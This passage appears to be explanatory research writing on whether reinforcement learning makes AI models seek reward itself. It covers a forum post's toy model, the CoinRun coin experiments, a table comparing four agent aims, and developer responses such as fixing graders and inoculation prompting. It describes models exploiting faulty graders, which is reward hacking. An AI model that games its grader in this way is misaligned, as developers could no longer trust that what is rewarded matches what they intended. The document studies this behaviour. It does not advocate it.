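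The forum post *Physics of RL* uses an earlier toy model to work out when reward-seeking becomes dominant. Each attempt at a task either includes reasoning about reward or doesn't, and both kinds improve with practice. If reasoning about reward gives better results on average from the start, and skill at it transfers between tasks at least as well as other skills do, then reward-seeking becomes dominant once there are enough tasks. Making it rarer at the start only raises the number of tasks required.

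Both conditions are open to doubt. One commenter pointed out that reward-seeking might still require knowing how to do each task, and would then save the model little effort. The commenter also observed that arithmetic transfers well between tasks too, though it has nothing to do with seeking reward. The post calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help with reasoning about reward.

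The prediction is compatible with the CoinRun experiments, although moving the coin in a few training levels made the agent there much more likely to pursue it. Variety removes an unintended goal only if some of the new situations make that goal less rewarding. The table shows how much reward equally skilled agents would earn with each of four aims.

| The agent's aim | Coin always at the end | Coin anywhere | Many other tasks | Tasks with a faulty grader |
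|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the end of the level | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Reach the coin | High | High | Low | Low |
| Do what the developers intend | High | High | High | Lower |
| Do what the grader rewards | High | High | High | High |

Moving the coin eliminates the first aim, and adding other tasks eliminates the second. No further task can eliminate the last aim, seeking reward, because reward is whatever the grader gives. More variety can even favor reward-seeking, since a larger collection of tasks is likely to include more graders with mistakes, and each mistake gives a reward-seeker an advantage over a model that does what its developers intended.

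Højmark and colleagues similarly warn that a wider range of training tasks may not remove reward-seeking. Their results don't test the prediction about variety, because the later versions of o3 had more training than the earlier ones and the comparison doesn't separate the amount of training from its range. A direct test would train copies of one model on different numbers of tasks, using the same amount of computing power for each, and then measure the gap in each copy.

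If variety can't separate the last two aims, developers need another way to influence which one a model learns. They can correct the graders' mistakes, so that doing what was intended earns as much as doing what is rewarded. They can also use inoculation prompting, which changes the instructions instead of the grading. If the instructions permit a model to exploit a faulty test, an obedient model will exploit it too and earn as much as a reward-seeking one. Redwood Research thinks this could bring well-intentioned models close to the highest possible reward. The two aims would then earn nearly the same reward, and according to Barzdukas and colleagues' second result, the outcome of a tie depends on which tendency was stronger before reinforcement learning began.
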